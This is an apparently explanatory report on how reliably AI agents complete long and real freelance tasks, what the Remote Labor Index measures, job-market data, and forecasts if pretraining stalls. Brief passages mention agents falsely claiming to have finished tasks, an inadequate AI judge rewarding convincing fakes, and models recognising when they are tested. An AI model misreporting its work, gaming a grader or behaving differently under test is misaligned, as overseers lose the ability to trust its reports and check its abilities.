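If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and the formula is the same as before. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The value of k was below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. The table shows what each value implies for a person or model with a 50% success rate at one hour.

| Length of task | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
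|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| 20 minutes | 79% | 70% | 63% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The revision raises the predicted success rates for long tasks and lowers them for short ones. Newer models fail less often at every stage of a task, but k has changed little, so their pattern of success hasn't become more like that of humans. Ord still sees an important difference between people and AI agents in this pattern, although the estimates for individual models are noisy.

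A falling failure rate doesn't prove that agents recover from their mistakes, because the same pattern appears if some tasks are easier than others, as Ord pointed out in 2025. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout each task, but its 50% horizon is 15 minutes for half of the tasks and four hours for the other half. Its average success rate is 45% at one hour and 36% at two hours. If all the tasks were equally hard, the success rate would fall from 45% to 20%. It falls less because nearly all the longer tasks that the agent completes are easy ones.

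The choice of curve matters most for work that must almost always be right. With k at 0.6, the agent's 99% horizon drops from about 50 seconds to about 3 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizon with any confidence, even though much useful work requires 99% reliability.

Computer-use agents also do worse on longer tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any of the longest tasks. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. In late November 2026, *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) reported that agents still fell significantly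 short of people on long tasks in a new benchmark covering computers, phones and the web.

More reasoning has helped only a little. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched from medium to maximum thinking, its partial score on OSWorld 2.0 rose from 33.9% to 41.5%, but it completed nine tasks in full instead of ten. Claude Opus 4.8 completed more tasks than GPT-5.5, but it wrote six times as many tokens and cost about $72 per task attempted, or about $350 per task completed in full. A person paid $30 an hour would earn about $48 for a task that took the median time of 1.6 hours. The cost has since fallen, if the software company Simular's own figures are right. Its agent completed 28% of the tasks at $15.70 per task attempted, or about $56 per task completed in full.

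RL suits this problem better, because its clearest strength is making occasional successes frequent. Developers can also reward an agent for catching its own errors. Training seems to have helped, since Anthropic found Fable 5.1 less likely than the company's earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. False claims of success are especially harmful because employers have to check everything to find them. But RL, as explained earlier, gets less efficient as reliability rises.

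An employer can't tell from an average score how consistent a model is. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of financial and other data analysis. If all the questions were equally hard, the model would be right about 91% of the time on each attempt, and its errors would be unpredictable. It could also be right every time on 62.5% of the questions and never on the rest. Its average score would then be only 62.5%, but it might be easier to use, because the employer could learn which questions to give to a person.

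## How much real remote work can AI agents complete today?

On the broadest test of real remote work, the best AI agent reportedly completed about 41% of freelance projects to a professional standard in November 2026, up from 2.5% in October 2025. The next-best agent completed about half as many. The test excludes work that requires dealing with clients or colleagues. Freelance market and payroll data show smaller changes so far, but much of that data comes from before agents could complete more than a few whole projects.

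### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues selected suitable categories from the 64 on Upwork and bought samples of past projects from freelancers in those categories. They collected 550 projects and kept 240, in fields such as 3D modelling, architecture, animation, game development, audio and data analysis. AI agents may not ask questions about a project's brief.

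Three trained evaluators judge each deliverable, and the majority decides whether it passes. The agent may leave out something minor if the professional also left it out and the client accepted the work.

In the first round, evaluators took about 11 minutes per comparison and agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. Many of the agents' failures were easy to spot. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes, and about 18% of the deliverables had corrupted files. The researchers also audited every AI deliverable that evaluators had accepted, which was practical because there were so few. They expected evaluators to take longer and agree less often as the work improved, so recent results probably depend on harder judgements than the early ones.

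The choice of projects affects the score in both directions. Mazeika and colleagues left out team projects, tutoring, open-ended roles and work whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Agents would probably do worse at much of this work. But they also left out content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects. They excluded most legal work because it involves personal data.

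Suppose an agent completes 41% of projects of the kinds in the index, 90% of writing projects and 5% of projects that involve clients or teams. If these three groups made up 60%, 10% and 30% of the market, the agent would complete about 35% of all projects. The shares are invented, but the example shows why the automation rate is not an estimate of how much remote work AI can do.

### From 2.5% to 41%

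The table shows how the best result changed. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects completed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Early reports of the July result, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, gave 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects at that point. Fable 5 had succeeded on 35 of those, so its final score had to be at least 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%.

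The November figure comes from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. It reports the index's ranking of 10 November, in which Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 with 17.9% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 17.1%. Without Fable 5.2, the record would have risen only from 15.8% to 21.3% in about four months.

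Small differences in this ranking mean little. For example, Opus 5.5 completed only one more project than GPT-6 Astra. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an official copy of the ranking, gives no confidence intervals. If we treat the projects as a random sample, the margin of error for Fable 5.2 is about 6 percentage points either way, which is far too small to explain its lead.

The Center for AI Safety said the rate was doubling every three months and suggested that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. That doubling time matches the past year's results. But the rate can double only once more without exceeding 100%, and the remaining projects are probably harder than those the agents have already completed.

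Agents completed cheaper projects first. In October 2025, Manus completed six projects worth $1,720 in total, or about $287 each, compared with an average of about $600 for the whole set. These six made up 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of the total value. All the agents' early successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

### What drove the rise

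The first and third rows of the table differ in more than the model, because the Center for AI Safety also gave the agents more time, more money and better software for the July tests.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 1 hour by default for agents using Scale AI's scaffold | 24 hours |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Scaffold | Scale AI's own, the open-source OpenHands or the agent maker's | Claude Code or Codex CLI, the programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, with the ability to use a desktop |
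| Review of the work | No separate reviewer | A second agent criticises the work until it is satisfied or the money runs out |

In October 2025, the agents spent far less than the limit, averaging $2.34 per deliverable. A larger budget would have helped little if the agents stopped early because they thought they had finished. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, and that adding a second agent as an independent critic improved the results and let larger budgets produce better deliverables.

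The July agents also had a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a graphics chip when a project needed one. An agent that can open its 3D model in the program the client uses might notice errors such as a missing wall.

The new set-up could account for much of the improvement from 4.2% to Opus 4.8's 8.3%. It explains less of the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which ran in the same scaffold with the same kind of critic. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but its tokens cost more, and the Center for AI Safety set both budgets so that most projects would finish within them. The model therefore probably accounts for most of the rise from 8.3% to Fable 5's 15.8%. It probably also accounts for most of the rise from Fable 5.1's 17.9% to Fable 5.2's 41.3%, unless the testers changed the set-up again.

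A model may improve because of a better base model, more RL or both. The quiz on recent events discussed earlier suggested that Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onwards came from a single pretraining run. If that is right, and the Fable models came from the same run, RL and other training after pretraining may have produced most of the gain since July. That would be the strongest evidence yet that reasoning models can get much better at remote work without new pretraining. But the quiz can't measure a model's size, and the analysis was speculative.

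A developer with a frozen base model could still use better scaffolds, longer runs and critics, but the last two make every project more expensive. By the earlier break-even formula, a customer with a $600 project could spend up to about $95 on each attempt, including checking, at Fable 5's success rate and $248 at Fable 5.2's. If each attempt usually cost the full $150, the customer would therefore have lost money with Fable 5 but could save money with Fable 5.2. For a project at the median price of $200, the limits are $32 and $83.

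### Why people still have to judge the work

Human judges are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI agent. The agent opened both deliverables in the appropriate applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it accepted about 3% of four earlier models' work, about the same share as human evaluators had accepted. They then tested it on two newer models.

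| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated the new models' success by a factor of two to three. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so its scores can be used to compare agents but not to estimate how much work they could take over.

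One project shows how a judge can go wrong. The client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model and examine its geometry, which requires computer skills that agents still lack. If a developer used a judge without those skills as the reward in RL, it could train its AI to make convincing fakes.

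People also found faults in Fable 5's better-looking work. One project was to redesign an engagement ring around a stone of a different shape. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the small claws holding the stone were too crude for a jeweller. The Center for AI Safety judged that no client would accept this ring or the other two Fable 5 deliverables in its examples.

### Longer projects were not harder

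Claude Opus 4.6 completed ten of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index, far fewer than we would expect from its time horizon as measured by METR. The model had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. If the horizon carried over to freelance work, the model should have completed roughly half of the projects.

A longer time horizon also made little difference at first. According to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, and completed nine projects. This comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements and the horizon for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain.

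The Center for AI Safety grouped the July results by how long each project had taken a professional and found that success stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. Across these varied projects, success depended more on the kind of work than on its length. The agents could not transcribe a piece of music or playtest a fast-moving game, which takes a skilled person little time, but they could finish some coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

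Project length may still matter. If the longest projects in the index were often programming projects, which suit AI, the overall line could be flat even though agents did worse on longer projects of each kind. GPT-5.5 also completed only 15 projects, so once they are divided into several groups by length, one or two projects can change the direction of the line. But the result undermines the common inference that once AI's time horizons reach a week or a month, it will be able to do most remote jobs that consist of projects of that length.

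In March 2025, METR wrote in its announcement of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant, and that the effect of their growing abilities on the real world was unclear. In METR's latest measurements, Kinniment and colleagues found that models' abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

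*METR time horizons now 10x year* calculates that time horizons on METR's own tasks have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. They now double about every three and a half months, down from every seven or eight. The faster estimate came after METR revised its task set, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large fraction of knowledge workers, though it measures software tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the graph also misleads about technical work. He cites OpenAI and Google data on their own staff's use of AI that imply much shorter time horizons than METR's. He finds that the horizon at an 80% success rate on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026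 than METR's trend would predict.

Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than benchmark tasks, which a program must be able to mark as right or wrong. This is plausible, but usage data are also biased, because employees choose which tasks to give an agent. As agents improve, people may give them harder and vaguer tasks, so the measured success rate could stay level even if the agents became much more useful.

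### GDPval and other tests of professional tasks

AI does better on OpenAI's GDPval, which uses tasks that resemble parts of ordinary professional jobs and has experts in each field compare the AI's work with a professional's. In October 2025, no agent could complete more than 2.5% of the freelance projects, but Mazeika and colleagues wrote that GDPval showed AI performing nearly as well as humans on tasks such as writing, web search and administration. They considered this a sign that AI could help many workers, but not that it could complete whole projects by itself.

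OpenAI also built an automated grader for GDPval. It agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another, and OpenAI does not consider it a full replacement for them. The Center for AI Safety had a bigger problem with its judge, perhaps because inspecting a 3D model is harder for an AI than reading a report.

An advertisement from the Remote Labor Index illustrates why the tests give different results. The project was a 60-second animation for a tree-care company, to go with a recorded voice-over. A test of office tasks might require only a script or a storyboard, which a language model writes well. A software test might require a program that synchronises pictures with sound, and involve running it to check that it works. In the Remote Labor Index, the agent has to deliver the finished animation, and it fails if the movement looks amateurish, however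 good the script is.

Newer tests of professional work fall between these extremes. One of Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* uses investment banking, corporate law and management consulting tasks that take several hours and require several office applications. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on it, plus or minus 4.7 points. Fable 5.1 scored 68.6%, almost four times its automation rate on the freelance projects. Most of the banking and legal tasks probably produce documents and spreadsheets, which models handle better than animations or building plans. Mercor also sells training data and evaluations to AI companies, so it benefits when they take its tests seriously.

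Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 professional workflows with checkable results, across 55 branches of industry. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9% of them, although its average score, which includes partial credit, was 77.4%. OSWorld 2.0 showed a similar gap. Claude Opus 5.5 used about four times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra but passed only one more task.

In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI gave AI several of his own work tasks, and it failed them all. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) expanded this into a set of tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The tasks require the agent to gather context and use tools, and the researchers judged its work by the standards they apply to people.

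Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the criteria. A colleague would still have to find and fix what they missed. Epoch AI is a small research organisation whose staff know a lot about AI, so other offices might get less out of the same models.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's effect on the economy. Test designers choose tasks that are easy to grade, and they often set the difficulty to distinguish between models rather than to compare AI with people. Developers also sometimes train their models for the tests. The Remote Labor Index doesn't need easily graded tasks because people are paid to judge the work, and most of its projects are private, which makes it harder for developers to train for them.

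### What has happened to freelance work

The index draws mainly on Upwork projects, so that marketplace is a natural place to look for AI's effects outside the laboratory. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through nearly 2.3 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026).

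The study also found that after ChatGPT appeared, a freelancer's education, job history, profile and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would be hired in the most exposed categories, while the hourly rate became more useful. One explanation is that clients now expect most freelancers to produce acceptable work with AI, and so choose by price. AI may therefore lower what experts can charge even where a person still does the work.

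Raw counts of job postings show larger falls. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) cites the data company Vollna, which analysed more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025. Postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including falls of 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Something besides AI may have been reducing demand on the platform, since almost every category shrank, so the difference between entry-level work and the rest is more informative about AI's effect than the total.

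Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was noticeably reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less. Most projects in the Remote Labor Index fall in that range, but agents completing such projects can't have caused much of this decline, because the best agent at the time completed about one project in 25. According to Huxiu, clients use ChatGPT to translate a document or design a poster themselves and never post the job. A client who would have paid a translator $50 may be satisfied with a rougher version that costs almost nothing, so AI can take work from freelancers long before it can meet their standards.

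AI also creates freelance work, though the evidence on pay is mixed. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting towards new combinations of skills and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. But according to Upwork figures reported by Huxiu, contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year while the average income per contract fell by 13%. The two sources probably define AI-related work differently. OpenAI and Upwork both have an interest in showing that freelancers can profit from AI.

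### What has happened inside firms

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks employment far beyond freelancing and software, using data from firms that use the American payroll company ADP. Since ChatGPT's release, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has differed only modestly from employment in the least exposed ones.

The difference is clearer for workers aged 22 to 25, who made up 7.4% of the sample in November 2022. Their employment trends varied noticeably with exposure to AI. The researchers also separated occupations in which people mostly use AI to do a task for them from those in which they mostly use it as an aid, and found that only the first kind of use was correlated with employment trends. We would expect this if AI were replacing some junior work, but the correlation could have other causes, such as companies hiring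 fewer beginners after expanding too quickly in earlier years.

Managers' accounts also suggest that AI has had a small negative effect on employment. In the survey described in S&P Global's *AI impact on employment 2026*, both manufacturers and service companies named higher productivity and revenue as the main benefits of their AI investments. Among large companies, the share reporting that AI had cut jobs was 8 percentage points higher than the share reporting that it had added them. The net effect was slightly stronger in manufacturing than in services, which is surprising if AI is mainly replacing office workers.

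S&P Global also found that 83% of the companies in its index of 1,200 large firms had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. It concluded that AI could not be the only cause of such widespread cuts. In January 2026, no agent had completed more than 5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so few of those cuts could have come from AI systems completing whole projects on their own.

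## What do forecasters expect if pretraining stalls?

Hardly anyone has published a forecast that assumes pretraining stalls. Most forecasts of AI progress extrapolate from trends driven partly by better base models, and their dates for automating office work range from 2027 to 2040 or later. Two sources come closer to the question, but neither gives a date or a probability for the automation of remote work. Toby Ord expects slower progress from 2027 because he thinks the cheap gains from adding compute are running out. An analysis from December 2026 considers what AI companies could still achieve if they agreed to stop improving their base models.

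### Ord's expected slowdown

In an online discussion in 2026, Ord predicted a slight slowdown in AI progress that year and a noticeable one from 2027. He expected this mainly because the easy gains from RL would run out after it was scaled up roughly another hundredfold, and because longer reasoning makes every use of a model more expensive. He also expected benchmark scores to overstate progress on other tasks, since RL mainly improves performance on the tasks that companies choose to train on.

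Ord suggested that adding compute might matter about half as much as it used to. He did not predict that progress would stop or even halve, and he allowed that new ideas might give companies something else to scale up.

His forecast will be hard to check. OpenAI's perplexity data show that base models improved steeply in 2026, so fast progress in 2027 would be weak evidence of what would have happened if they had stalled. A slowdown also might not show on METR's graph. Ord expected time horizons to keep growing partly because companies were spending more on inference, and that growth would count as progress on a test that ignores cost.

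### How long could spending make up for a stall?

On METR's software tasks, the leading models cost about one-thirtieth as much as a person. A company could therefore use 30 times as much reasoning before the model became as expensive as the person. By the earlier estimates, it takes 200 to 1,000 times as much inference to replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. At the less favourable rate of 1,000, the increase in training compute that 30 times the inference can replace is

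100^(log 30 / log 1,000) ≈ 10

If training compute would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, a tenfold increase equals about 1.4 years of growth. At the more favourable rate of 200, the same spending replaces a 19-fold increase, or about 1.8 years of growth.

Falling prices would extend this period. To keep up with fivefold annual growth in training compute, inference per task would have to grow 6- to 11-fold a year. A rough estimate is that prices would fall 2.5-fold a year without progress in pretraining, which would offset part of that increase. More RL on the frozen base model would also help. By Ord's rule, quadrupling RL compute each year has the same effect as doubling inference each year, and the customer doesn't pay for it on every task. The table shows how long progress could continue at its old pace before the model cost as much as a person.

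| | At a rate of 1,000 | At a rate of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant prices | 1.4 years | 1.8 years |
| Prices fall 2.5-fold a year | 2.3 years | 3.6 years |
| Prices fall 2.5-fold a year and RL compute grows fourfold | 4.2 years | 14 years |

The last row is much too optimistic to take literally, because inference compute can replace training compute only over a few orders of magnitude, and fourteen years of fivefold annual growth would be nearly ten.

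Once the model cost as much as a person, progress would slow to whatever pace falling prices and RL could support. If prices fell 2.5-fold a year and RL didn't help, that would be about 40–50% of the old pace.

Checking and failed attempts reduce how much more a company can spend on reasoning. In the earlier example of a $120 task with a 50% success rate and $30 of checking, a $4 attempt can become only 7.5 times as expensive before the company stops saving money. If prices stay constant, that increase is equivalent to 0.8 to 1.1 years of growth in training compute. The figure would be somewhat higher if longer reasoning also made the model more reliable.

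Chips could run short sooner. If every task took 30 times as much reasoning, the chips that might otherwise do the work of 50 million people at the end of 2026 would do the work of fewer than 2 million.

This calculation assumes that thinking longer improves the work. Maximum thinking did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6 complete more of the long computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, and extra tokens soon stopped helping on HealthBench. If a task depends on a fact the agent never saw, or on a skill that neither pretraining nor RL has taught it, a company gains nothing from being able to spend 30 times as much. The calculation is therefore more useful for programming and mathematics, where models can check their own work, than for the parts of office work that agents still fail.

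### Forecasts that automation could come in 2027

The most prominent short-term forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, this means that an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development very much.

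The main new evidence for Lifland and his co-authors was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors convert these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. In their most aggressive forecast three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

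Their simple extrapolations of several recent trends put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027. That median moved later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May. Most of these methods rely on the same recent acceleration, so they are not independent.

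The AI Futures Project has often revised its forecasts. At the end of 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A few months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved executive director Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher then fell from about 2030 to 2027 after the METR report. These revisions may be reasonable responses to new evidence, but they suggest that the next report could move the dates by years again.

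In the group's model, a shortage of chips would have a different effect from a true plateau. The model measures progress in effective compute, which counts a more efficient algorithm as if it were extra chips. Suppose chips increase training compute fourfold a year and better algorithms make it three times as productive. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year and takes about 2.8 years to grow a thousandfold. If the growth from chips fell to twofold a year, this would take 3.9 years. Slower growth in chips therefore delays each milestone without ruling it out. In a complete pretraining plateau, neither more chips nor better algorithms would improve pretraining much, and only the growth that went into RL and inference would still count.

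Even the model's estimate of the effective compute needed to automate coding relies on data from a period when base models were improving. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) make this estimate from time horizons, AI companies' revenue, or how much faster AI makes those companies' engineers. They prefer the last method because nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough. All three measures reflect better base models as well as RL and longer reasoning.

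It is unclear how much of Anthropic's acceleration would have happened if pretraining had stalled. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration in late 2025, according to a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. Better pretraining methods could still have contributed. A METR employee quoted by thezvi thinks that getting more out of the same compute is a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. If some of those gains came in pretraining, the AI Futures Project's dates are too early for a world where pretraining has stalled.

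Outsiders can't settle this from the METR report. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Some commentators who take the report seriously are more cautious about 2027. For example, thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year a little below 50%.

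### Forecasts that it will take longer

Ege Erdil worked on forecasts at Epoch AI before he co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025), he gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated. He argued that extrapolating trends in AI's economic impact gave about a decade, but he expected those trends to slow.

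One critic used the same kind of extrapolation and got a much earlier date, around late 2029. In 2025, AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and tripling annually. If automating remote work were worth $20 trillion a year and AI companies captured 10% of that, they would earn $2 trillion, or 100 times as much. At the same growth rate, that would take a little over four years. The critic didn't trust revenue much as a forecasting method, and the difference between the two estimates shows that small changes in the assumed growth rate move the date by years.

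Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), about five years earlier than his 2025 estimate. If "full automation" also includes physical jobs, his estimate for remote work alone may have moved by more than five years. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. An intelligence explosion means a rapid acceleration in which AI improves itself until it is more competent than any human expert. The two agreed that the difference between their forecasts was not huge and that society needed a plan in either case.

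Neither man's forecast depends on pretraining stalling. Erdil thought progress would take decades even with more compute and better base models, so a stall would presumably move his dates later. How much later depends partly on whether pretraining was the main obstacle.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that the METR report is evidence only about automating AI research. A system that excels at research may still lack data about law, design or management, and collecting that data can take time however clever the system is. Tadepalli also finds it plausible that tasks without clear right answers will hold AI back, but has not investigated the question closely. The distinction between AI research and other work matters here because much office work lacks the large amounts of code and the program-measurable results that AI research has.

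The data discussed earlier from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI, which Naam cites, give some support for caution. Noahpinion summarises two further arguments by economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Both would matter more in a stall, because companies would lose one of their main ways to turn money into more capable AI.

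Employers also take time to replace workers after the release of an AI that can do their jobs. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. His view is compatible with the AI Futures Project's 35–65%, which concerns what AI will be able to do rather than how quickly employers will change.

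### A plateau by agreement

Companies could also create a plateau on purpose. Jakub Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, proposes that developers agree on a limit for perplexity and don't train better base models until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The agreement would specify what they must achieve before going beyond the limit, such as developing a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's chain of thought. Companies would then set the next limit in the same way.

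Pachocki expects models at a log-perplexity of 0.68–0.70 to have further new abilities, but also to be harder to audit and more likely to recognise when they are being tested. AI might also speed up safety research, but he doubts this will happen fast enough to justify accelerating pretraining as much as possible.

No such agreement exists yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports common limits, but Hindustan Times questions whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept them. Companies would also need a fair way to compare models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average per token. In the earlier tokenizer example, a model scored 0.90 on a 100-token passage. Another model that predicted the passage equally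 well but divided it into 130 tokens would score 0.69 and appear to have reached Pachocki's range. Averaging per character would remove this particular distortion.

Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no models with lower perplexity for at least several months. They think a third party could easily create a shared test set, but they worry more about cheating. A company could add training data that worsens the model's perplexity in a way that is hard to reverse, or train the model to predict several tokens at once. It might be unclear whether either breaks the rules. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to reveal abilities the company had hidden.

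An agreed plateau would also be easier to end than one caused by a shortage of text. Companies could keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them in their largest models. If those methods tripled training efficiency each year, a company that left the agreement after two years could make a ninefold jump in efficiency almost at once. A thief or a company outside the agreement could use the same discoveries. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well. They still support the simpler limit because delay gives people time to prepare, and companies might lift the limit gradually or never.

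The two versions could affect customers very differently. A limit on perplexity alone would let developers build smaller, cheaper base models that still reached the permitted score, so the price of existing abilities could keep falling quickly. If the agreement also restricted pretraining research, developers would lose much of that saving, and companies that wanted to automate more work would have to rely on RL, longer reasoning and cheaper chips.

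Larsen and colleagues doubt that a perplexity limit alone would hold AI back for long. They find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough to build a superhuman AI researcher on. If so, that system could most likely build even more capable AI despite the limit. This is the most direct published answer to what would happen without further pretraining gains, but it is tentative, gives no probability, and concerns AI research rather than remote knowledge work in general. Tadepalli's objection applies here too, since a system that could improve AI within the limit might still have to learn most office work from data that nobody has collected.
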